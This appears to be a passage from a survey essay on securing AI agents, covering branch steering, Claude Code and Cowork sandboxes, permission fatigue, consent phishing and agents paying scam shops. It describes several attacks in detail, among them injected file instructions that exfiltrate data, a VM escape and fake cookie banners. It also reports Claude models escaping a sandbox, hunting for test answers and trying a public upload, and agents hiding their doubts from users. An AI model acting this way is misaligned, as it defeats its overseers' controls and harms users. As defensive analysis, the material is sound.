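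The results over several attempts are optimistic for real use, because a task counts as done if any attempt succeeds, and someone would have to be able to tell which one did. Making five attempts would also be undesirable for some tasks, such as buying shoes. The isolated design also used 1.88 times as many tokens as the ordinary agent.

The gap remained with a newer model. In a later test by some of the same researchers, Claude Sonnet 5 completed 51.0% of 361 tasks as an ordinary agent and 38.8% when it had to plan in advance, with up to five attempts per task. Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, attribute this to the difficulty of predicting what the screen will show, and suggest training models specifically to write such plans. *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026) also found that an agent working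 step by step recovered from errors more often than one that planned everything first, but it recommends full plans for highly structured websites, including standard online shops.

### Steering the agent down a permitted branch

Adding branches to the plan lets an attacker influence which one runs. Foerster and colleagues call this *branch steering*. The attacker makes the quarantined model report something false, and the interpreter then takes a branch that the plan allows but that serves the attacker's goal.

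In the paper's main example, an attacker buys an advertisement and makes it look like a cookie banner. Nearly every plan for using a website includes a step that looks for a cookie banner and clicks to close it, so the agent clicks the advertisement and lands on the attacker's site. The attacker doesn't give the agent any instructions or add a step to the plan.

Foerster and colleagues tried two defences. One compared the screenshot with the page's underlying code. It caught the fake banner in simple image advertisements, where the code contained the label "Advertisement", but missed it in interactive ones, where the attacker could replace that label. The other used a second model to check whether the first model's choice was sensible, but it had trouble telling fake banners from real ones without also blocking harmless tasks. Advertisements with slightly altered pixels got past both defences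 by making the quarantined model give a plausible explanation for clicking in the wrong place.

A fixed plan would stop both the mail attack and the profile attack on the shopper if it contained no step that opened her mail or edited her profile. But a careful planner might add a branch for shops that email customers a confirmation code. That branch would open her mail, find the code and type it into the shop's page. A review that looked like a request for a code could trigger the branch, and perhaps cause the quarantined model to return something other than a code. A plan that handles more surprises contains more branches like this one.

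CaMeL's policies could limit the damage in principle, but Foerster and colleagues left them out because a policy about a click can't specify what the click does. Their later system, COBRA, applies policies to the requests that clicks produce, using a modified version of ceLLMate. Before the agent sees any page, the privileged model writes limits for each branch, such as which sites it may contact and which values it may send. Each branch's limits end when the plan moves to another branch. In the shopper's case, COBRA could let the confirmation branch send only a six-digit number, and only to the shop.

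Zingrillo and colleagues built a 101-task benchmark for branch steering. Attacks succeeded 94.4% of the time against an ordinary agent and 89.5% against one that only fixed its plan in advance, so AgentDojo results had been a poor guide to this kind of attack. None succeeded against COBRA, which completed 97% as many ordinary tasks as the agent with only a fixed plan. But an attack counted as a success only if it broke the limits then in force. This result is therefore better evidence that COBRA enforces its limits than that the privileged model chose the right ones.

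Making the limits precise also requires the website's help. ceLLMate uses sitemaps, which list what a site's requests mean. In tests on another benchmark, COBRA without sitemaps blocked all five attacks that contacted a different site but none of the fourteen that stayed on the same site. With sitemaps, it blocked all nineteen. Sitemaps that the researchers generated by having software explore websites covered every operation needed for 18 of 25 tasks.

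Sitemaps can't help with information that never appears in a request. When the request that places an order doesn't include the total, COBRA, like ceLLMate, has to read it from the screen. Zingrillo and colleagues acknowledge that the quarantined model may confuse the shop's price with one an attacker has put in an advertisement or review, and that COBRA can't reliably enforce a spending limit in this case. The shopper's $120 limit would then depend on the quarantined model, which the design assumes an attacker controls.

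## Sandboxes around Claude Code and Claude Cowork

CaMeL fixes an agent's steps in advance. Anthropic's products let its AI model, Claude, choose steps as it works, but limit the files and network addresses it can reach. They use operating-system features to do this, as Chrome does for its renderers. In a May 2026 account, Anthropic described the designs and several ways they had failed. Anthropic chose which failures to include, and outside researchers have since found a flaw that contradicts part of the account.

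The account covers harm from users who request something dangerous, outsiders who plant instructions, and the model itself. Claude models have escaped a sandbox to finish a task and searched a project's history for the answers to a coding test, though nobody had told them to. A boundary can help in all these cases because it works the same way whatever the agent's reason for trying to cross it.

### Three places to run an agent

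| Product | Where Claude's commands run | What they can reach | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai, the chat service | A temporary container on Anthropic's servers | Files in that container | The user's computer and other customers' data |
| Claude Code, a coding agent | A sandbox on the user's computer | Most files for reading, the project folder for writing | Changes to other files; the network, unless the user allows an address |
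| Claude Cowork, for general office work | A virtual machine, at first on the user's computer | Folders the user has chosen | The rest of the computer, including saved passwords and keys |

A container is a group of programs that the operating system keeps apart from everything else on the machine. On claude.ai, the container disappears after the session, and the design is mainly meant to protect Anthropic's servers and to protect customers from one another. A user risks little, but Claude can't work on the files on her computer.

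Claude Code uses sandboxing tools that come with macOS and Linux. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), the limits also cover any program that a command starts. This is meant to close the command-line loophole that Li and colleagues found. The sandbox has to restrict both files and the network. An agent with open network access could send out the user's keys, and one that could change any file could disable the sandbox and then use the network.

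Cowork's users can let Claude read a folder, change it, or change it without deleting anything. At first, Cowork ran the whole agent inside a virtual machine (VM), a simulated computer with its own kernel, and nothing outside the VM could grant the agent an exception. By contrast, Claude Code has a privileged process that decides for each command whether to sandbox it, so a persuasive injection or a careless click can let a command run outside the sandbox.

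Anthropic later moved Cowork's main program out of the VM because Cowork stopped responding whenever the VM failed to start. The commands Claude writes still run inside the VM. Anthropic also moved out local connectors, add-on programs that give Claude more tools, and left it to companies' administrators to decide which ones to allow. The VM doesn't control what Claude does in online accounts either. If our shopper connected her mail to Cowork, an attacker who hijacked the agent could reach her mail again.

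### Keeping credentials outside

Each design tries to keep passwords and keys away from the commands Claude runs, because a key that never enters the sandbox can't be stolen from it. Cowork leaves the user's credentials in her computer's password store and gives the VM a single-session token with fewer permissions. Anthropic can cancel this token without affecting the user's login.

The web version of Claude Code does something similar for git, which programmers use to store and share versions of their code. Anthropic gives the sandbox a limited credential that only a proxy outside the sandbox accepts. When Claude uploads code, the proxy checks that it is going to the permitted branch (a separate line of work within a project), attaches the real key and forwards the request to GitHub. OpenSSH's monitor likewise signs data for the child process without giving it the private key. A hijacked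 agent could still upload bad code to the permitted branch, but it couldn't steal the key and use it elsewhere.

### Do people read what they approve?

Claude Code originally relied on user approval for protection. Claude could read files freely but had to ask before changing a file, running a command or using the network. Users approved about 93% of these requests, and within weeks Anthropic saw signs that they were paying less attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an approval rate of 97%.

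If 95 out of 100 requests are harmless, an attentive user will approve about 95, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Anthropic has better evidence from an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers had no project of their own to lose, which may have made them less careful than they would be at work.

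Phone users had similar trouble long before AI agents. In 2011, Android showed people a list of an app's permissions before they installed it. Felt, Ha and colleagues, in *Android Permissions* (2012), surveyed 308 Android users online and interviewed another 25 in person. About 17% of each group looked at the list when installing an app. Of the 24 interviewees whose attention the researchers could assess, ten didn't know the list existed. Another ten knew about it but didn't look, though three of them said they used to.

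Many who did look would not have understood what they read. Only 8 of 302 people in the survey answered three questions about permissions correctly. The permission to make calls appeared under the heading "Services that cost you money", and nearly as many people thought it let an app charge their credit card as knew it let the app make calls. Felt and colleagues also asked the 25 participants whether an app on their own phone could send text messages without their knowledge. Nine answered correctly, which was no better than guessing. To know that an app can't send messages, a user has to know that doing so requires a separate permission and notice that it is missing.

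Claude Code's users are mostly programmers who can read the commands they approve, so they are more likely to approve a harmful command through inattention than through lack of understanding. Some may also grant more access than they intend. By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approved certain commands automatically. Many of these rules covered interpreters such as Python, which can run practically anything.

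Android's designers showed the permission list before installation because they feared that frequent warnings would teach people to click "OK" every time. Felt and colleagues found that people ignored the list anyway. They recommended dropping warnings about low risks and suggested that new designs might avoid dialogs, for instance by letting something the user already does grant the permission. Chrome's upload button and Cowork's folder selection both work this way.

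People may also review a request more carefully when it covers more. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes but only 3% of individual permission requests. This difference is a reason to ask people a few important questions instead of many small ones, though users may disagree with plans more often.

### Fewer questions inside a boundary

With the sandbox on, Claude can run commands without asking, and the user is notified only if Claude tries to reach something outside it. In Anthropic's own use, this reduced permission requests by 84%. The user can skip those decisions because a bad command can damage only what is inside the sandbox, mainly the project folder. Anthropic also publishes a ready-made container in which Claude Code can run unattended.

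The 84% figure counts permission requests, so it doesn't show whether there were fewer accidents or whether people read the remaining requests more carefully. But if people were approving nearly everything anyway, replacing those requests with a sandbox removes little supervision.

A sandbox also takes work to maintain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that someone has to configure it for each new capability, and that tasks needing the network or the rest of the computer break the isolation. Anthropic therefore built auto mode, in which a classifier, instead of the user, approves or blocks commands. The classifier receives the user's messages and the actions Claude proposes. Like Chrome's User Alignment Critic, it doesn't read the web pages and files that might contain an attacker's text.

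The classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. In the experiment with 1,053 testers, it did much better than people, blocking 937 of the dangerous commands. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker than the experiment because the people who chose each mode may have been doing different kinds of work.

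In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code for most individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its apps. Auto mode, like Chrome's injection classifier, does not provide containment.

Willison agreed that auto mode was better than asking people to approve every action, but pointed out that it would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands. Later that month he described an attack by Johann Rehberger, who said it worked 80% of the time against Claude Opus 5 in auto mode. In a few runs, the classifier allowed a malicious program to start and then blocked Claude's attempt to stop it. Willison and Rehberger both recommend running agents in a container or VM with restricted network access and no keys inside. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

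### Assumptions that failed

Claude Code asks users whether they trust a folder when they open it. Anthropic had assumed that nothing in a project could act before the user agreed, but Claude Code used to read the folder's settings before asking. Those settings can include commands that run automatically, so a project downloaded from a stranger could run code before the user had answered. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws that could be exploited before the user had consented to anything. Claude Code now waits for the user's answer before reading a project's settings or running their commands. Chrome similarly locks a renderer to a site before loading the page.

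Cowork's designers assumed that an approved address was a safe destination. Cowork needs Anthropic's servers to work, so its network filter allowed their address. But anyone can have an Anthropic account, including an attacker. In January 2026, days after Cowork launched, researchers showed that hidden instructions in a file could make Claude upload the user's other files to the attacker's account. The Decoder reported that no step required a person's approval. Anthropic added a proxy that passes requests to its servers only if they carry the token issued to that session. The proxy has to run inside the VM because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from those of any other customer.

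Claude's built-in protections rely on the user's own words expressing what she wants. In February 2026, during an internal security exercise, a researcher emailed an employee a prompt and asked him to run it. It looked like routine setup instructions, but one step had Claude send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. The employee was fooled and ran it. The researchers then tried the prompt 25 times, and Claude sent the credentials 24 times.

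Willison had warned of this kind of attack in 2023, and it would also get past CaMeL's separation of models. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the environment would have worked, such as blocking the upload and keeping the credentials folder out of Claude's reach. The researchers then posted the prompt in the company's internal chat to discuss it, and someone pointed out that some company agents read the chat. They added a marker to the conversation so they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

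Anthropic had also not foreseen that isolation would hide Cowork's activity from companies' security teams. Many companies install software that monitors each computer for signs of an attack, but it can't inspect Cowork's VM and detects only that a VM is running. Administrators can now export records of what Claude did, but Anthropic acknowledges that these don't replace live monitoring because they are available only afterwards.

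### What an approved address allows

After the Cowork leak, Anthropic concluded that approving an address grants the agent every function available there. Hardy's compiler had a similar problem: it had permission for a whole directory when it needed only one file.

Other cases support this conclusion. When an upload to an internal drive failed at Anthropic, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. The auto mode classifier stopped it, but a network filter that allowed the site for ordinary work would have let the report through. Willison described another case in claude.ai, where Claude could open only addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned, or that were linked from pages it had already opened. A researcher, Ayush Paul, showed that an attacker could learn the user's name, city and employer from which of the attacker's links Claude followed.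 In response, Anthropic stopped letting Claude follow links from pages it had opened. Chrome's check on addresses that the model writes wouldn't close this channel, because the attacker writes the links.

Lists of approved addresses are still useful because they block the rest of the internet. Limiting what the agent can do at an approved address is harder, because the guard has to account for how that service works. Anthropic could write such a guard for its own servers and for git. For an ordinary shop or forum, somebody would have to describe what each request does, as ceLLMate's sitemaps do.

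### Do newly written guards fail first?

Anthropic also concluded that developers should be wary of security software they write themselves. Its own network proxy had failed, while widely used components, such as the software that runs its VMs, had held up. The settings flaw fits this pattern, because Anthropic wrote the trust question itself.

In July 2026, The Hacker News' *Claude Cowork Flaw Could Let AI Agent Escape Its VM* (2026) reported that researchers at Accomplish AI had used a flaw in the VM's Linux kernel to let Claude read and write files all over a Mac. This attack fits the pattern less well, because the component that failed, Linux, is among the most heavily tested software in the world.

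The flaw was so damaging because Anthropic chose to share the Mac's entire disk with the VM and rely on the VM's kernel to hide everything except the selected folders. If Cowork had shared only those folders, the same kernel flaw would have exposed far less. Anthropic had claimed that nothing on the computer outside those folders was visible from inside the VM. According to The Hacker News, Anthropic closed the researchers' report without issuing a fix. New versions of Cowork run in the cloud by default, which avoids the problem, but people who choose to run it on their own Mac are still exposed.

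Chrome's experience with operating-system and hardware flaws also suggests that tested components fail once attackers put enough effort into them. Anthropic's evidence comes from a handful of incidents in new products, where researchers probably tried the newest parts first. Tested components are still the better choice, but a designer also has to ask what a failure in one of them would expose.

### Four agent runtimes compared with operating systems

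Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, tested how well other developers' agents use protections from operating systems. They compared the model to an untrusted user, the agent's tools to system calls (the requests programs make to the kernel), and the runtime, which is the software that runs the agent, to the kernel itself. Li and colleagues made a similar comparison for coding agents. Pirch and colleagues chose four open-source runtimes for personal assistants that work on a user's own machine and can install add-ons, called skills, written by strangers:

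- OpenClaw, the popular original
- IronClaw, a rewrite that puts security first
- Nanobot, which its developers keep small so that people can review it
- NemoClaw, Nvidia's wrapper, which runs OpenClaw inside a container

They ran sixteen attacks on each runtime and counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three tries. They mostly used the recommended settings, though they had to turn on Nanobot's sandbox. The table groups their results by the protection that should have stopped each attack.

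| Protection (number of attacks) | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled access to tools (2) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Isolation between users and skills (5) | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Sandboxing (5) | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Network filtering (2) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Protected records (2) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| All successful attacks (16) | 16 | 7 | 7 | 11 |

Seven attacks succeeded against IronClaw and seven against Nanobot, but only 12 of the 16 attacks applied to IronClaw, partly because it has fewer features, while 15 applied to Nanobot. The totals also count all attacks equally, although changing the agent's own program is worse than reading its instructions.

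Sandboxing worked well against the attacks it was meant to stop. OpenClaw has no sandbox by default and failed all five tests, while the other three runtimes had two failures in total. But a sandbox around an agent doesn't separate the people and skills that share it. All four runtimes let one user obtain another user's secret, and all four sent messages to people who had not contacted them. NemoClaw's container isolated OpenClaw from the rest of the computer but didn't change OpenClaw's internal structure.

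On an ordinary computer, each program has its own memory, but in these agents the output of every tool goes into the same context, so one skill's output can influence what the agent does with the next. Pirch and colleagues propose giving each tool call a separate context with only the data it needs, and labelling each piece of text with its source. This resembles the separation in CaMeL and SPIDES.

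The researchers also found that OpenClaw's own security check, which looks for a particular dangerous instruction in the code of skills, recognized only one way of writing that instruction.

Pirch and colleagues ran their main tests with Qwen3.5, an open-weight model, and repeated them with others. With GPT-5.5, only 5 of the 16 attacks worked against OpenClaw, while IronClaw's total barely changed, from 7 to 6. The choice of model therefore mattered a lot for the runtime with the fewest limits, more than their conclusions suggest. But to save money, they hadn't tried hard to adapt the attacks to each model, and when Gemini 2.5 Pro refused to reveal another user's secret, a simple prompt injection changed its answer.

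## Consent pages and fake shops: harm within the agent's authority

Sandboxes, origin lists and fixed plans protect a user by blocking actions that her task doesn't need. But an agent can still do harm through an action these checks permit, because the action looks like an ordinary use of the authority she gave it. In 2026, researchers tested agents that could approve a stranger's access to the user's account and agents that could pay dishonest websites.

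### Approving access on a genuine page

Many websites let a user give another company's program access to her account without revealing her password. The program sends her to a consent page, which names the program, the account and the permissions it requests, and she clicks to approve. In an attack called consent phishing, criminals register their own program with a real provider and lure people into approving it. The page is genuine and the user is properly signed in, so checking the address reveals nothing wrong.

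An agent in her browser can click the button for her. Hossen (2026), in *The Agent Clicks Approve*, tested whether text on one web page could make an agent do this on another. The attacker could write on a page that the agent would read, but could not change the user's request, the model or the service that held the account. The agents used browser-use, an open-source framework, with Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.5. Hossen built two scenarios on a local server:

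- **Consent.** The user asks only for a summary of a page about exporting billing data. A two-sentence note on that page presents an access approval as a step that has to come first.
- **Webhook.** The user asks the agent to complete any pending setup tasks in a guide. A note there supplies a webhook, an address to which the service will automatically send the account's billing events. The address belongs to the attacker.

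Without a defence, the agents did what the attacker wanted in all 73 runs, approving the permission request in 53 and registering a webhook in 20. In the 92 runs where harmless text replaced the note, no agent attempted either action. The consent page showed the requested permission as a code containing the word "privileged", and one version also asked the reader to review the request before approving. The agents still approved it and described the approval in their final answers as progress on the user's task.

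The perfect score is for two models shown a prominent, direct note. On an earlier version of the pages, gpt-5.4 approved the request in 4 of 10 runs, and a less direct note in small print worked on Haiku 4.5 in 4 of 10 runs and never on gpt-5.4. A real provider might also ask for a fresh sign-in before sensitive permissions are approved, but the test service did not.

It is hard to say whether these agents were hijacked or deceived. They followed a stranger's instruction, but the note falsely claimed that the user's task depended on the approval and never told them to abandon the task.

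Web developers defend against forged requests by checking that they come from the service's own form, but this doesn't help here because the agent opens the real page and presses the real button. Hossen calls the agent a confused deputy. Like Hardy's compiler, it gets its authority from one party (the user) and its choice of target from another (the author of a web page), and nothing checks that the authority was meant for that target.

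### Comparing the request with the user's task

Hossen first told the agent in its prompt that page text was untrusted and that only the user's task could authorize an approval. Haiku 4.5 still approved the attacker's request in 7 of 10 runs. With the same instruction, only 1 of 10 attacks succeeded on the earlier pages, whose markup labelled the note as untrusted, so a developer who tested on those pages would have greatly overestimated the instruction's effect.

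The other defence was a check in the service itself. Before the agent starts, the service receives a list of what the user's task authorizes. The list gives the program and account for an approval, and the exact address for a webhook. A request for a summary authorizes nothing, so its list is empty. The agents still tried to complete the attacker's action in all 70 runs with this check, and the service refused all 103 of their requests. It accepted the action in all 73 runs where the user had named it.

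Hossen also tested a case in which the user had authorized a program for one account but the page requested access to another. Haiku 4.5 submitted the wrong approval in all five runs, and the service refused it. GPT-5.5 detected the mismatch in all eight of its runs and submitted nothing.

This check works like the lock Site Isolation puts on a renderer. It can succeed because software can look up whether the user named this program and this account.

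The check also has practical limits. Hossen's software for reading tasks recognizes only two fixed sentence forms, and free-form requests would need the kind of translator that Christodorescu and colleagues consider an open problem. The service has to recognize that an agent is using the account and receive the list through a channel that web pages can't influence. If the user had only asked the agent to finish the setup, the check would also refuse a legitimate webhook, so she would have to name the address herself. The Decoder reports that OpenAI similarly recommends explicit instructions over broad ones.

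Even when the check worked, the attack could continue through the agent's report. In 49 of the 53 consent attacks that the service blocked, the agent told the user in its final answer that approving the access was a next step. If she followed that advice and clicked the button herself, the service would have no basis for blocking the approval. Hossen recommends that the service notify the user of its decision directly.

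### Paying a fake shop

The consent attacks made agents do something the user had never requested. A fake shop needs only the purchase she did request.

In August 2025, researchers at the security company Guardio used an AI website builder to create an imitation Walmart store from a single prompt. They opened it in Perplexity's Comet browser and told the agent to buy an Apple Watch. Guardio's *Scamlexity* reports that Comet found the watch, filled in the saved address and card details, and completed the purchase without asking for confirmation. In other runs it refused, or left the checkout to the user. Guardio, which sells protection against scams, didn't publish how often each outcome occurred, so the test shows only that such a purchase could happen.

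A controlled study, *ScamWorld*, followed in November 2026. Scam websites disappear quickly, and testing agents on live ones would give criminals money, so Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 363 reported scam websites in 26 languages and simulated the payments. They built 53 honest websites in the same way. They gave agents ordinary requests, such as buying an online course, and counted an agent as deceived if it took the final step, such as paying or submitting a password. In a separate test, they asked the agents directly whether each website was a scam.

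| Model | Deceived during a task | Completed tasks on honest sites | Recognized scams when asked | Called honest sites scams when asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 11% | 94% | 96% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 18% | 100% | 88% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 18% | 100% | 100% | 9% |
| Kimi K3 | 23% | 100% | 99% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 26% | 96% | 99% | 2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 35% | 100% | 98% | 6% |

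The agents went ahead with 28% of scams that requested a payment but only 2% of those that requested passwords, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet. Websites that sold goods or services they would never deliver deceived the agents 31% of the time.

In 220 of the 492 cases of deception, the agent had mentioned a specific risk before it went ahead. One agent questioned a $150 deposit to a private owner, which the page's terms excluded from the rental price, and then paid it. When deceived agents expressed a concern, they usually gave the user's request as their reason for continuing. Some treated a spending limit as approval for unexpected fees, though the user meant it as a restriction.

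Most of these models could recognize the scams. They identified 97% of the scam websites when asked, including 95% of those that had deceived them. For three of the models, Wu and colleagues added one sentence to the user's request warning that some websites might be scams. The deception rate on payment tasks fell from 34% to 2%, while completion on honest websites fell by three percentage points. Telling the agents that their payments were real and irreversible had almost no effect.

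A permanent warning might work less well outside the laboratory. When asked directly, agents misidentified about 4% of the honest websites as scams, averaged over the six models. If one unfamiliar shop in 200 were fake, an agent with that error rate would flag about eight honest shops for every fake one it caught, and users might start to ignore its flags.

Real fraud may also be harder to spot than these tests suggest. Many dishonest shops show no sign of fraud until the goods fail to arrive. Wu and colleagues wanted to test decisions that an agent could get right, so they made sure every website showed some evidence of fraud before the final step, which meant adding it to about half of the sites. They also didn't test people on the same websites, so we don't know whether the shopper would have done better than her agent.

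### Why the payment gets through

Barth and colleagues wrote that Chrome trusts its browser process to act as the user but trusts its renderer only to act as the web. A shopping agent reads the web and also acts as the user, so its designers can't remove its ability to pay without making it useless.

Designers can still put a reference monitor between the agent and the payment, but it may be unable to distinguish a real shop from a fake one. Suppose two shops have the same page, price and card form, but only one has any shoes to sell. The monitor decides from the request, the policy and its own records, which could all be the same for both shops at the moment of payment. Any rule would then give the same answer for both. If the monitor refuses, the shopper can't buy from a shop she hasn't used before, and if it allows the purchase, she sometimes loses her money.

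Limiting the agent to shops the user has bought from before would block most fake shops, but it would also keep the agent from finding a better price elsewhere.

In the mail attack, copying an email to a stranger's site is wrong whatever the stranger's page claims. The harm in the fake shop depends entirely on whether the seller will send the shoes, and separating websites, files or models does not let the monitor determine that.

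### How browsers contained phishing

Phishing is a useful test of this argument because it is also deception, and engineers have contained much of it. Chrome's 2008 sandbox was not designed to stop phishing, but the browser highlighted the site's domain name in the address bar and showed a full-page warning before known phishing sites. It also displayed an extra indicator when a site had a certificate that requires stricter checks of the owner's identity.

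These measures rely on an attentive user or an up-to-date list. According to research that Wu and colleagues cite, Google's Safe Browsing list flags fewer than one in five phishing websites, after an average delay of 4.5 days. Safe Browsing was active in Comet during Guardio's tests but didn't block the fake Walmart. It also missed a real phishing page that imitated Wells Fargo and had been online for several days. Comet opened that page from a fake email and prompted the user to enter their bank login.

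A list of good websites isn't available either. Eric Lawrence, who works on Microsoft's equivalent of Safe Browsing, writes on his blog, text/plain, that the closest thing his team has is a list of popular sites, which might not include an honest small shop.

Password managers store each password with its website's address and offer to fill it in only there. Someone fooled by a lookalike page doesn't get the usual offer, though she can still copy the password by hand.

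Security keys remove that option. A security key is a small device that a user plugs into her computer to sign in. Lang, Czeskis and colleagues, in *Security Keys*, present it as a defence against phishing and against attackers who sit between the user and the website. Signing in to a bank works like this:

1. When she registers the key, it creates a pair of linked codes for the bank's website alone. The bank receives the public code, and the private one never leaves the key.
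2. When she signs in, the bank sends a fresh random number. Her browser passes it to the key together with the address of the page she is on.
3. The key signs them with the private code for that address, and the bank checks the signature against its public code.
4. On an imitation of the bank's page, the browser passes on the imitation's address. The key has no private code for that address, so it can't produce a signature that the real bank would accept.

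Passkeys use the same method but usually keep the private code on a phone or computer, or in a password manager.

In a year-long study with researchers from two American universities, Google (2019) found that adding a recovery phone number to an account blocked up to 99% of bulk phishing attacks and 66% of targeted ones. HotHardware's *Google Preaches Importance Of Basic Account Hygiene To Combat Hackers* gives the results for stronger checks.

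| Check at sign-in | Phishing attacks blocked | Targeted attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Code sent by text message | 96% | 76% |
| Prompt on the user's own device | 99% | 90% |
| Security key | 100% | 100% |

A code sent by text message is weaker because the user can read it and type it into the wrong page.

People who choose to use security keys may be more careful than others, which would make the keys look more effective than they are. Google's staff had no choice after early 2017, when the company made the keys compulsory following a two-year trial with a workforce that CyberScoop put at over 50,000. KrebsOnSecurity (2018) reported that none of Google's 85,000 or more employees had lost a work account to phishing since then. This claim comes from Google and covers only reported or confirmed takeovers, but zero in about a year and a half is remarkable for a company that attackers have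 every reason to target.

By using security keys, Google in effect assumed that its staff would be deceived and limited what a deceived person could give away. The keys don't make anyone harder to fool. But if an employee believes an imitation page is real and touches her key, the attacker still gets nothing that works on the real site, because the signature depends on the page's address and not on her judgement. A security key protects a deceived agent in the same way.

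### What a machine can check about a seller

Security keys work because a sign-in secret belongs to one website, which the browser can recognize by its address. But shoppers want to be able to pay shops they have never visited, so browsers that tie a saved password to a single site will offer a saved card to any shop. In Guardio's test, Comet took the card details for the fake Walmart from the browser's own storage.

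Identity checks can still catch some fake shops. If the user asks for a watch from Walmart, software can compare the shop's address with Walmart's. The plumber's altered invoice could fail a similar check if the bank had a record of which account she had paid before. But Wu and colleagues found that websites with a plausible address under their own brand were more likely to deceive agents. Such a shop doesn't impersonate anyone, so an identity check would correctly confirm its name without showing whether it will deliver.

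Software can also check the payment method. Of the 363 rebuilt websites, 167 directed payments to a personal account or another channel outside the normal checkout. A fixed rule against such payments would have blocked many of these scams without anyone having to judge the seller. But it would also stop the user from paying an honest private landlord, and it would not stop fraudsters who accept ordinary cards.

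Other evidence about a seller's honesty comes mostly from the seller, who can adapt it to the buyer. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026) describes 1,200 conversations in which AI models ran a common marketplace scam, offering a free item if the buyer paid for delivery in advance. The same models played the buyers, who ranged from credulous to guarded, and 61% of the conversations ended in a payment. The paper reports that only one type of buyer stopped the scam, and that sellers could get past that type too through fakery.

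### The agent as an employee who may be conned

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) instead compares an agent to a customer-service worker who can give refunds, because the most effective real attacks on agents now resemble the tricks that con artists use on people. Filtering out these attacks poses the same problem as detecting a lie. The worker's employer expects some customers to mislead her, so its software limits how much she can refund and flags suspicious emails. OpenAI advises developers to apply the controls that a human worker would have in the agent's position. Fortune (2025) quoted the company as saying that prompt injection, like scams, was unlikely ever to be fully "solved".

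A deceived agent is more like this worker than like a renderer, because the worker is still trying to serve her employer and needs some of its authority to do her job. The refund desk is an easier case than the shop, though, because the company can check its own records when a customer claims that a refund never arrived. The shopper's agent has to judge a stranger's promise about the future, which no record can confirm.

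The Decoder called the comparison with scams on people misleading. Guardio points out one important difference, which is scale. A con artist has to fool employees one at a time, whereas a trick that works on one copy of a model may work on every user's copy. The trick is also cheap to run, at most $18 for the 1,200 marketplace conversations, or about 2.5 cents per payment.

Companies that expect employees to be conned usually rely on a few controls, each of which would leave the shopper with some of the risk.

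**Limited authority** keeps a single loss small. It doesn't prevent losses below the limit, and a fraudster can set his price to stay under it. The fake shop charges $95, which is within her $120 limit.

Sign-off requires a person to approve the agent's payment. That person sees the same convincing page, and people tend to approve requests without reading them. She may also not learn about the agent's doubts. In 164 of the 220 cases in which a deceived agent had noticed a specific risk, the concern appeared in the model's internal reasoning but in none of its messages. A confirmation that listed those doubts would give her more information than one that showed only a price. OpenAI has a broadly similar confirmation for data. When ChatGPT is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation, the software may show the user the information and ask her to confirm. That may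 not alert her to a fake shop, however, because she expects the seller to receive her address.

Reversible payments let a user recover her money if she notices the fraud in time, so fraudsters prefer methods that are hard to reverse. In ScamWorld, agents paid private individuals in 22% of the cases where a website told them to. A rule that the agent may pay only by card would help, since software can enforce it.

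**Redress** means compensating the victim afterwards. When an employee is conned, the employer normally takes the loss and can spread the cost over its whole business. A shopper whose agent is conned has no employer to do this. Her bank might refuse a refund because she told the agent to buy the shoes, and the agent's developer might say that it did what she asked. She also has to discover the fraud first, which can take a long time if an investment site shows her invented profits.

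### How much a spending limit helps

Defenders of containment can reply that it still limits the loss. The fake shop costs the shopper $95, while a hijacked agent with free access to her bank account could cost her everything in it. This is a good reply when the purchase is a pair of shoes, since many people already accept a small risk when they order from an unfamiliar shop.

A limit in the browser isn't enough, though, because once the agent has typed a card number into a fake shop, the criminals can use it elsewhere. Some banks issue card numbers that work for only one shop or one payment. Like a security key's signature, such a number is useless anywhere else, so only the $95 would be at risk if the criminals stole her card details.

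Within the spending limit, the model's judgement matters more than any boundary. If an agent with a $120 limit lost the full amount whenever a payment scam deceived it, the 34% rate that Wu and colleagues measured for three models would mean an average loss of about $41 per scam. At the 2% rate they measured with the warning, the average loss would be $2.40 under the same limit. Training and prompting only reduce the chance of a mistake, so they are a poor basis for protecting a mail account from hijacking, but they are the main protection against a dishonest seller.

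A spending limit also can't be lower than the cost of the task. An agent that pays a company's suppliers needs a limit high enough to cover the largest invoice, so it protects least against the most expensive mistakes.

A spending limit can't prevent all of the harm. In Hossen's consent scenario, the attacker's access would last after the agent's session ended and wouldn't count towards the limit, so that case needs the check against the user's task. Ten of the rebuilt websites sold prescription medicines without a prescription or a valid licence. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash completed the purchase on 60% of them and Kimi K3 on 30%. A spending limit would cap what the user paid, but the medicines might still harm her health.
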